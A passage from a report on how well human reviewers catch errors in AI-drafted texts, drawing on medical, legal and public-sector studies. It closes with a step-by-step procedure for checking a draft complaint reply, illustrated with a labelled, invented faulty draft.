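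This is a reason for a complaints office not to rely on seniority alone. It is also a reason not to give routine drafts to new staff on the grounds that the software does the difficult part, because new staff are the least likely to notice its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify.

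The mammography figures themselves do not carry over to complaint replies. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for any patient. The radiologists were also judging images, and they could not check their judgments by looking up a rule.

### Errors of omission

Reviewers may also miss what a draft leaves out, such as the physiotherapist's right of appeal. Sánchez reports a similar problem in an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The experiment was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

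People do better when they have the source beside them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians who read a text alongside its source document found 50.4% of the omissions, and treats this as an optimistic upper bound. In another study it cites, twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found between 42% and 92% of them, with an average of 61.8%. This is easier than noticing that a fluent letter does not answer one of the complainant's questions, because a missing word usually leaves a gap in the sentence.

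A handler who compares a draft with the complaint has a good chance of noticing that the draft omits the lost wages, because the physiotherapist asked about them. The missing right of appeal is harder to notice, because it appears in neither the complaint nor the search results.

### Errors left in lawyers' finished work

Experiments with lawyers have mostly measured the quality of the finished work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with upper-level law students, whose six assignments included writing persuasive letters and analysing court complaints. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before answering. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that 127 students took part, and that there were 11 hallucinations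 in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent AI. The students without AI produced 4, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), an announcement by vLex, which sells Vincent AI.

If every student completed all six assignments and the researchers divided the work evenly, each condition had about 250 pieces of work. That makes roughly four hallucinations per hundred pieces with o1-preview and one or two per hundred in the other conditions. With numbers this small, the difference between 3 hallucinations with the retrieval tool and 4 without AI could easily be chance, so the trial does not show that the tool made the students more reliable than they were on their own. It does suggest that the tool's sources were of some use. The hallucinations without AI show that people also cite things that do not exist.

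The trial does not give a detection rate, because the counts cover only the hallucinations left in the students' final work. The students may have removed many, or the tools may have produced few. The counts also exclude ordinary mistakes such as a wrong deadline. LawNext reports mixed evidence on whether either tool improved accuracy, although both improved clarity, organisation and professionalism and shortened the work on five of the six assignments.

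In the passages that vLex quotes, the researchers describe the AI-assisted work as more polished and largely free of typing errors. A superior who has learned to check untidy letters more closely would lose that signal.

A later trial bears on whether lawyers who use AI still understand their material. According to Midwest Frontier AI, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published it in April 2026, and it involved about 100 law students. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* reports that students who used AI early in a task did better later, even after the researchers took it away. This is encouraging for offices that want to use AI for legal research and have handlers write the reply themselves, but it is little evidence of how well those handlers would review a finished draft.

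*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants reporting illegal online content had to choose the legal provision it violated, with help from an AI that sometimes erred. Some received a conventional recommendation with an explanation. Others received "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, participants with evaluative assistance chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than the others. The Commission's plan to have CHAI offer several solutions for each issue resembles evaluative assistance only if the suggestions come with reasons both for and against them.

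### Civil servants and algorithms

Research on public officials looks more reassuring at first. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc expected to find automation bias in public decision-making but did not. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second experiment confirmed this.

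Those two experiments used members of the public. A third, with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, also found no special deference to algorithms. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The civil servants may therefore have been unusually wary.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human, which is a narrower question than whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who accepts wrong advice equally often from both shows no automation bias on this measure, but would still let the same number of faulty drafts through. The study's finding is therefore compatible with the poor detection rates in medicine and with the experiment in which physicians did equally badly with wrong advice from either source.

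In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, which the researchers attributed to greater awareness of discrimination after the scandal. The risk is still relevant to complaints, where a draft stating that an applicant never sent in a certificate may seem more believable if the handler already thinks of people from the applicant's country as disorganised.

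Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* similarly trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition when they used a realistic mock version of a crime-prediction system. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition in this way gives a complaint handler some protection against absurd drafts, but much less against plausible ones, such as a draft that proposes closing a complaint when the handler has closed fifty like it. It can also lead the handler to reject a good draft when the software has correctly found that this complaint is different.

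Each of these experiments concerned a single prediction or recommendation. A letter contains many statements, so an official may reject its conclusion and still overlook a wrong date.

Two other trials are closer to office work, but neither measured whether reviewers caught errors. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland that found gains in quality and speed that depended on the task, but the experiment did not include planted errors. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on access to food benefits in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

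### Comparing the experiments

The four medical experiments in the table gave professionals wrong output and recorded what they did with it. The experiments used different measures, so an office should not average their results.

**Four experiments with wrong output**

| Experiment | Participants | Share of output that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Participants missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts |
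| The trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians with AI training | 3 of 6 recommendations, in one group only | Average score of 73.3%, against 84.9% with sound advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians in dermatology | About 1 in 8 answers | Right final answer in about a third of the cases with wrong advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions, after 10 correct ones | 19.8% to 45.5% of these images rated correctly, depending on experience |

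Errors were frequent in all four experiments. In an office with good software, perhaps one draft in fifty would contain a material error. A handler who has approved forty-nine sound drafts may expect the next one to be sound too, and so could catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in the laboratory. This would fit the explanation Biro and colleagues offer, that reviewers become less vigilant after many good drafts. But none of the four experiments compared rare errors with frequent ones under otherwise equal conditions, so this remains a reasonable suspicion.

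In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25%. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The rate looks low beside the other results only because it is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right.

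The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed much of the wrong advice, so time alone does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. They also had much longer than the one minute that Britain's education department expects a reply to take with its drafting tool.

No faulty reply went to a real patient, and participants might have been more careful if somebody could have come to harm. But they also knew that researchers were studying them and had no long queue of messages waiting, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An official who signs a letter in her own name and has to answer for it may therefore behave differently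 from a volunteer in a simulation.

### What applies to complaint replies

The detection rates in these experiments do not apply directly to complaint replies. A complaint handler usually has weeks rather than minutes, the law is written down, the facts are mostly in the file, and in many offices a superior also reads the letter. These conditions should help reviewers catch errors that can be found by comparing the draft with a document. They may help less when the file is long and the document that contradicts the draft is hard to find.

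The handler is also less likely than the physicians to find out about her errors. A patient who gets worse after a bad reply will probably contact the doctor again, but a complainant who misses a time limit because of a wrong letter may never learn that it was wrong. The handler then doesn't find out either, and her confidence in the drafts grows.

Some of the findings probably carry over to complaint handling, because they concern how people read rather than what they know about medicine. Professionals can approve of a tool, trust it and edit its drafts while missing most of its errors. Citing a source on the right subject can make a wrong statement more convincing. Training and experience at best reduce the problem. An office with no figures of its own would be prudent to assume that a handler who only reads through a faulty draft will miss the error at least half the time.

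This does not show that handlers would make fewer mistakes without the software. Testing that would require giving similar complaints to two groups of handlers, one with drafts and one without, and counting the material errors in the letters each group sends. The Commission could have made this comparison with the completed cases it used to test CHAI, since it already had the replies its staff wrote unaided.

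## What happens to drafts in daily use

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation had to deal with the draft on the screen. In daily work, clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. American hospitals have the longest record of AI-drafted replies to the public, and researchers there have measured how often staff use the drafts, how much they edit them and how long the work takes.

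### Patient messages in American hospitals

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, most of which used simulated or archived messages. In the four studies below, clinicians answering real patients had drafts from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Researchers usually count a draft as used if the clinician starts the reply from at least part of it.

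**Four studies of drafts in live use (a dash means that the review lists no such result)**

| Study (all 2024) | Staff | Volume | Drafts used | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119, mostly physicians | 21,323 drafts | 12% | – |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians, later 44 staff including 17 nurses | About 10,200 drafts | 17.5%, later 35.8% | – |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162, mostly physicians | 9,621 drafts | 20% | No change |
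| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 52 physicians with drafts, 70 without | 10,679 replies | – | Longer reading, no change in reply time |

Tai-Seale and colleagues ran a randomised waiting-list trial in which 25 physicians got the drafts at once and 27 got them later. Physicians with drafts spent more time reading and about the same time replying, and their replies were longer. The reading likely took longer because they had two texts to read instead of one. In examples from the trial, physicians kept the pleasantries, the part of the letter that least needs checking, and rewrote the substance.

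In the study by Garcia and colleagues, physicians and other staff took as long as before, but their scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. That relief has some value even if the tool saves no time. But a manager can't learn much about how many letters staff can answer in a day by asking them whether the drafts help. In the study by English and colleagues, more than 90% of the nurses believed that the tool made them more efficient, though the study included only twelve.

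Researchers at New York University found that responses were about 7% faster with AI drafts, a much smaller gain than Britain's education department expects from its drafting tool. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In live pilots, they found low use, a nearly universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings.

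*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University's medical centre. Six volunteer physicians judged drafts on a spreadsheet beside real patient messages, while analysts kept improving the instructions to the model. Two volunteers left early. The other four all voted against adopting the tool, because reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental effort and the hospital's existing software could do much the same job.

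Two physicians then reviewed 201 of the later drafts, written by the older GPT-3.5. They found only strengths in 53 drafts, only weaknesses in 55, and a mix in the rest. In 89 drafts, they found a weakness in the information given. Of these, 56 answered general messages, and among those 56, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know and 11 were wrong. A draft could have several faults. The most common fault was therefore an omission, which reviewers find hard to notice. These counts are rough because the physicians agreed only moderately when working separately and did not have the patients' records.

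All these figures come from models now two or three generations old, and the Ohio State software had access to only a small part of each patient's record. Clinicians would probably keep more of what a current model writes. But a better model will not remove the extra reading, because a complaint handler has to read every draft carefully to find out whether it is good.

The hospital studies in the table also measured use, edits, time and opinions, but not errors in the replies that patients received, which is the information a complaints office most needs. Afshar and colleagues found that staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, which looks much better than the simulation, where 35% to 45% of physicians sent faulty drafts unedited. Part of the difference is that clinicians at work can discard a poor draft before they start editing. An office loses most of this protection if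 the software fills in the reply field automatically and managers ask about every draft that staff discard.

### Summaries in British asylum cases

The British Home Office has tested AI in asylum decisions, where far more is at stake than in most complaints. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who decides the claim. The official may rely on the summary when writing a letter, though the tool doesn't draft letters itself. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 decision-makers used the tool in the first phase of the pilot and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Participants logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

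Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. They recorded these times themselves, and the saving does not account for the work of the technical specialists who checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it. The specialists removed the 9% of summaries they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

This is a rare published error count by someone other than the user. However, the decision-makers never saw the summaries that the specialists had rejected, so the pilot cannot show how many of those faults the decision-makers would have caught. The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this is about six officials.

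Quality assessors re-examined a sample of decisions, whose size the Home Office does not give, and found that a similar share held up in both groups. None of the 11 users interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, since physicians in the message simulation also thought well of drafts whose errors they had missed. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said that this reduced the time they saved. Without references, an official who doubts a sentence has to search 50 pages for its source.

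A second tool, which searches the Home Office's policy papers on asylum seekers' countries of origin, did better on this point. Fifty officials used it on 270 cases and reported saving 37 minutes per case compared with a group that handled 214 cases without it. This was more time than the summarising tool saved. The officials who used the search tool said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. The Home Office requires officials to open the full policy paper before relying on an answer.

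The Home Office has since introduced both tools across its asylum work, the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. In their briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original material, and they want the government to suspend both tools. Alsherif, the lead author, works for the Open Rights Group, which is a campaigning organisation. The government has answered, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that officials cannot use either tool by itself to decide a claim.

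Both statements can be true, since an official may have the whole transcript available, as the government says, and read only the parts that the summary led her to. The critics' case depends a good deal on what replaced the specialists. If nobody now reads every summary before it reaches a caseworker, and the error rate is the same as in the pilot, about one summary in eleven reaches her with a fault that she has no duty to look for. The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's known limitations and monitoring accuracy during a wider rollout, and figures from that monitoring would be more informative than the pilot's.

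### Supervisors at Citizens Advice

Caddy, an assistant for the charity network Citizens Advice, comes closer to complaint drafting. An adviser helping someone with a debt or a benefits claim asks Caddy a question, and it writes an answer from approved sources. In the pilot, which ran in six local offices for four to six weeks, a supervisor had to approve each answer before the adviser could use it. Stanford Law School describes this as one of the charity's founding rules for the tool.

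The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the British government unit that developed the AI assistant Caddy, published the trial results itself. i.AI's *Caddy* reports a randomised trial in which 80% of answers were good enough to pass on without revision, typically within four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

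The 80% appears to be the share of answers that supervisors approved without changes. If so, it depends on how carefully the supervisors checked as well as on the quality of the software's answers. Supervisors could produce that figure whether they read each answer against the benefit rules or glanced at it between calls. The reported results include no second check of the approved answers. The advisers' confidence doesn't show that the answers were right either, since an adviser who trusts a wrong answer will pass it on more firmly.

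Caddy now serves more than 40 offices, and its developers' description of the safeguard has changed. *Building better frontline services*, from i.AI, says that Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". This may be loose wording, but if supervisors no longer see every answer, somebody has had to decide which ones they check. A high approval rate is a tempting reason to check fewer answers, but it would be a good one only if the office knew that the approved answers were right.

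### Kingsland and other disputed reviews

Officials usually leave no trace of how they reviewed a text. Steven Hsieh, a reporter, looked for such traces by sending 150 records requests to more than 120 American local governments, asking for the chatbot conversations behind their rules and policies. One official, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave him a full export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh's report in Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, describes him as a busy man in a city of about 20,000 people who often does work that a lawyer or communications officer would do elsewhere.

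In October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow (water running the wrong way through the pipes). ChatGPT offered to turn its first draft into a complete ordinance, then to add a fee resolution, then a guide for staff and customers, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The session took about three minutes, according to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the investigation. Two weeks later, the city approved the package almost unchanged, including a $25 annual registration fee that the water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge.

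For the ordinance on data centres, Spell pasted in rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked ChatGPT to adapt them for Kingsland. The council passed the result 3–0 in March 2026. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that it confined large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, although Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The council had also voted without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. The city later acknowledged that the ordinance needed more work, and its manager apologised, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council eventually rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

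Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) treats the short sessions as evidence against this claim, but they are weaker evidence than they look because a three-minute session shows only how long the drafting took. Somebody could have read the backflow package closely at any time in the following two weeks.

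The errors are much better evidence. Anyone who compared the data centre ordinance with Kingsland's list of zoning districts would have found that one of the districts it named did not exist, and the water superintendent could have corrected the fee if someone had asked him in time. Any review that took place did not include these two checks. Hsieh also asked Spell what certain terms in another resolution referred to, and Spell replied that he would have to ask GPT. An official who cannot explain the text he has put forward lacks the competence or the information that meaningful control requires, however long he spent reading it.

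Kingsland is one city, using a free general-purpose chatbot, and it was the only one to hand over a full export, so its practice may be better or worse than that of the governments that refused. The case also concerns ordinances, which a council has to pass in public. A reply to a complaint normally goes out without a vote or public scrutiny, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for longer.

Records from two cities in Washington state are more mixed. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) read thousands of pages of chat logs, mainly from Everett and Bellingham. The mayors of both cities said that staff review all AI-generated content for bias and inaccuracy. When an elderly resident wrote that he could not afford his utility bills, a Bellingham official asked ChatGPT for "a sympathetic response". Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a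 letter written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt, and later could not remember whether her staff had told her that ChatGPT wrote it.

The same logs show staff catching errors. A finance official rejected a reference to a document that did not exist. Another employee noticed that ChatGPT had described 29 public comments as concerns about growth when most of them supported more housing. The city council later approved updates to Everett's development plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. These employees knew their subject and had the source in front of them, as a complaint handler should.

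ChatGPT also cited an invented state law when an Everett police officer asked it for a social media policy, but Sanford lists this among the errors in the chat logs, not in a document the city issued. Courts have issued decisions with such errors. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told Senator Chuck Grassley that staff in their chambers had used generative AI to draft orders that the judges later withdrew. The opinion from Neals's court contained quotations that did not appear in the judgments it cited. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. That review was skipped because the drafts looked ready to issue.

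### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Most of these organisations report how often people changed the software's drafts, because the computer records this automatically. The share of drafts corrected is c = f × d, where f is the share of drafts with a material error and d is the detection rate. The office sees only c. The residual error rate, which is the share of drafts sent out with a material error, is r = f − c, and the office cannot calculate it without knowing f.

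Suppose three offices each correct four drafts in every hundred.

**Three offices with the same correction rate (invented figures, per 100 drafts)**

| Faulty drafts | Detection rate | Drafts corrected | Replies sent with a material error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 33% | 4 | 8 |

The first office has good software and excellent reviewers, while the third misleads eight complainants in a hundred, yet their reports to management would look the same. In practice, the reports are even harder to interpret because an edit log also counts changes of style. A handler who never opens the directive can still have an edit rate of 100% by rewriting every greeting.

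i.AI's evaluation of Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme, shows the difficulty at scale. As i.AI's *Insights* reports, 125 reviewers assessed more than 85,000 responses on disability benefits and employment support. They left the suggested themes unchanged for 73% of responses and took 19 seconds per response. Choosing a theme for a short comment may well take 19 seconds. But the same two numbers would also fit reviewers who accepted most suggestions without much thought. In an earlier evaluation with the Scottish Government, expert reviewers also worked through each of more than 2,000 responses manually, which gave i.AI something to compare the software with.

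Changes in the rate over time are also hard to interpret. In a follow-up to the study by Afshar and colleagues, use of the drafts rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but by then the researchers had added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians. The nurses may have received easier messages or liked the tool better. In a complaints office, a falling edit rate could mean that the supplier has installed a better model, that the office has begun to send simpler complaints to the software, or that handlers have stopped checking the drafts.

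Making edits compulsory would not help reviewers catch errors. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off entry before an organisation approves an AI-drafted text. This records that somebody opened the document, but a handler can comply by replacing "Dear Madam" with the complainant's name. The physicians in the message simulation who edited a faulty draft but left the error in would all have met this requirement.

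The ambiguity will get worse as the models improve. A handler who changes nothing stands out within a week if half the drafts need rewriting. But when 98 in 100 drafts are sound, careful and careless handlers both approve nearly everything, and only someone who already knows which two drafts are wrong can tell the handlers apart.

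## Checking a draft before it is signed

The procedure below starts with the complaint and introduces the generated draft only at the third step, because a handler who reads the draft first has little else to judge it by.

1. Read the complaint and the file with the draft closed.
2. Note the points that need an answer and a provisional view on each.
3. Split the draft into claims that can be right or wrong.
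4. Open the source behind each claim.
5. Look for what is missing.
6. Test whether the conclusion follows.
7. Edit, reject or approve.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on people who were not answering complaints, and the results are mixed.

### A file and a draft with five errors

Suppose the physiotherapist applied on 2 March and sent the last missing document on 16 March. On 30 March the authority confirmed that her file was complete, and in June it wrote that it was consulting the professional association. On 2 October she complained to the Commission. The software proposes this reply:

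> Dear Madam,
>
> Thank you for your complaint. The authority has six months to decide from the day it confirmed that your file was complete (link to a Commission reply from 2019). The Court of Justice held in 2003 that this period stops while the authority consults the professional association (link to the judgment). The authority is therefore not yet late. In the meantime, you may start work at the clinic under supervision (link to a page on temporary services). If the authority exceeds the time limit, you can appeal under national law (link to Article 51(3) of Directive 2005/36/EC). We will make sure you receive a decision within four weeks.

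The letter, the 2019 reply and the judgment are invented for this example. Within the example, every linked document exists and the sentence about appeals is correct.

### Forming a view before seeing the draft

The handler keeps the draft closed while she lists the physiotherapist's two requests, a decision and compensation, and looks up Article 51. Her note might read: "The decision was due on 16 June, or 16 July with the extra month, and the authority is late. We cannot order a decision or award damages, but a national court may. Ask the physiotherapist whether we may name her to the member state."

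Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately if they do so before seeing an AI system's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of participants who gave their judgment before seeing the wrong assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who gave it afterwards.

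The advantage disappeared at the next step, when participants had to confirm or modify the wrong assessment. Of the people who had judged the case before seeing it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right on all three faulty cases.

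Of the 74 participants who had judged first, only 10 ended with the machine's wrong assessment, while 32 gave the right answer and 32 compromised on "medium". A complaint handler can make the same compromise by replacing "six months" with "a reasonable time". The letter then contains no wrong deadline, but the physiotherapist still doesn't learn that the authority is late. The handler should therefore keep her note beside the draft and check every difference between them against the source. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party decide when the person's and the machine's assessments differ, though they did not test this.

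Other experiments on judging first have also had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe one in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants in which three measures meant to force people to think for themselves all failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not much like effortful thinking. Writing down a view first takes a few minutes and probably helps, but it does not replace the later steps.

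### Opening the source behind each claim

The handler now opens the draft and divides it into claims. The first sentence with a link contains two claims, the length of the period and its starting date, because either can be wrong. The other claims are that the period stops during consultations, that the authority is not late, that the physiotherapist may start work, that she can appeal, and that she will have a decision in four weeks.

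The 2019 reply gives a six-month limit, so the link is accurate. A handler who only compared the sentence with the linked document would approve the error. She also has to check Article 51 itself, because an old reply is not an authoritative source for a deadline.

The judgment also supports the sentence that cites it, but it dates from 2003 and so interprets a directive that Directive 2005/36/EC later replaced. Article 51 does not pause the deadline during consultations. The page on temporary services covers professionals established in one country who work occasionally in another. The physiotherapist wants a permanent job, so she could end up practising illegally if she relied on the sentence that cites this page.

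Links help most when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A link to Article 51(2) makes checking that easy, but a link to the first page of a long judgment may not, so an office should require links that open at the exact passage. A cited passage can also mislead. In the dermatology experiment, physicians often gave up a correct answer because a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

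Review can work very well when the reviewer has something definite to compare the text with. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors usually leave a word that does not fit what the speaker said. The six-month limit fits its sentence, so reading alone is unlikely to work as well.

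### Marking the doubtful passages

Software can also mark the passages that need attention. The consultancy Accenture and researchers at MIT tested this with 140 Accenture research professionals, who prepared two executive summaries from ChatGPT output. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, purple marked text that matched the prompt or available data, orange marked possible falsehoods, and blue marked material from the prompt that the output had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw two, and a third saw none.

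Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that full marking helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Marking only the errors and omissions gave a better balance between accuracy and speed. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives no detection rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Participants who had seen markings were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of errors. An office therefore can't find out whether marking works by asking its staff.

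*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares marking with two other measures. About 400 people recruited online answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, half of which was wrong. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice. For a second group, the words the model had been least certain of appeared in red or pink. A third group received the argument without the answer and had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

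**Responses to good and bad advice on logic questions**

| Form of the advice | Rightly kept to their own answer when the advice was wrong | Rightly followed the advice when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| With uncertain words marked | 62% | 52% |
| With the answer left out | 63% | 58% |

Marking and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people follow less of the good advice, although those declines could be due to chance. This side effect was clearer in a second task, in which people estimated the number of objects in a picture. There, leaving out the answer raised the share who resisted bad advice from 15% to 43% but lowered the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice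 relative to their first attempt. None of the three measures significantly improved the final answers in either task.

Accenture's tool marked text by comparing the output with other material, while the red and pink words in the other experiment showed only the model's confidence in its wording. A model that has just retrieved an old reply with a six-month limit may assign high confidence to "six" even if that limit no longer applies. A complaints office should therefore mark differences between the draft and its legal sources, and tell handlers that unmarked text still needs checking.

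Warning cues raised physicians' scores in the earlier trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As registered, the trial combined a figure for the model's usual accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals for each case, so the result does not show which of the two helped.

### Missing points and weak conclusions

To find what is missing, the handler goes back to her list and looks for a sentence in the draft that responds to each of the physiotherapist's requests. She finds none about compensation. She then considers what else someone in the physiotherapist's position would need to know, such as whether the complaint suspends the time limit for going to court.

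Checking for missing answers needs a separate pass because reviewers naturally work on the words in front of them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, and rearranged long paragraphs into lists. These corrections matter, but a handler who makes ten of them can easily feel she has reviewed the letter thoroughly even though she hasn't noticed that an answer is missing.

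Testing the conclusion means asking whether it would follow if every claim before it were true. The draft's conclusion does follow, because if the six months ran from 30 March to 30 September and the consultation paused them, the authority still had time left. Both premises are wrong, but only the sources show this, so the test comes after the source check. The test also catches a different problem in the draft's last sentence, because nothing in the letter gives the Commission any power to produce a decision within four weeks.

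Questions from the software might help the handler at this point. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 214 people recruited online in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Participants reviewed AI-written drafts, together with the software's plan for writing them, in five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

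Participants asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those asked what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. An office that wants to add such questions should first test them on its own drafts, since an unhelpful question takes time on every letter.

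### Editing, rejecting or approving

By now the handler has found all five errors.

**The five errors and the steps that find them**

| Error in the draft | Step that finds it | What the handler finds |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to decide | Opening the source | The link leads to an old reply, but Article 51 gives three months and one possible extra month from the complete file |
| The 2003 judgment on consultations | Opening the source | The judgment interprets a directive that is no longer in force |
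| Permission to start work | Opening the source | The linked page covers temporary services, not a permanent job |
| No answer on compensation | Looking for what is missing | The request is on her list and has no matching sentence |
| A decision within four weeks | Testing the conclusion | The Commission cannot order the authority to decide |

Her provisional view would already have made her doubt the six months, the claim that the authority was not late, and the promise. It would not have helped with the permission to start work, which she had no reason to think about until she saw it.

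She could edit the draft, but little of it is usable. The main conclusion is wrong, and a letter patched together from it might keep a trace of the old reasoning. A practical rule is to reject a draft whenever its main conclusion fails, and to edit it when the conclusion holds and the errors are local. In this case she writes a new letter from her notes:

> Dear Madam,
>
> The authority had to decide by 16 June, three months after you completed your file, or by 16 July if it extended the period. Both dates have passed. The Commission cannot order the authority to decide, nor can it award you compensation. You can appeal under national law against the failure to decide, and a national court can order a state to pay damages under certain conditions. We recommend that you check the court time limits now, because your complaint to us does not suspend them. You need recognition before you start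 work at the clinic. If you allow us to disclose your name, we can ask the member state about the delay.

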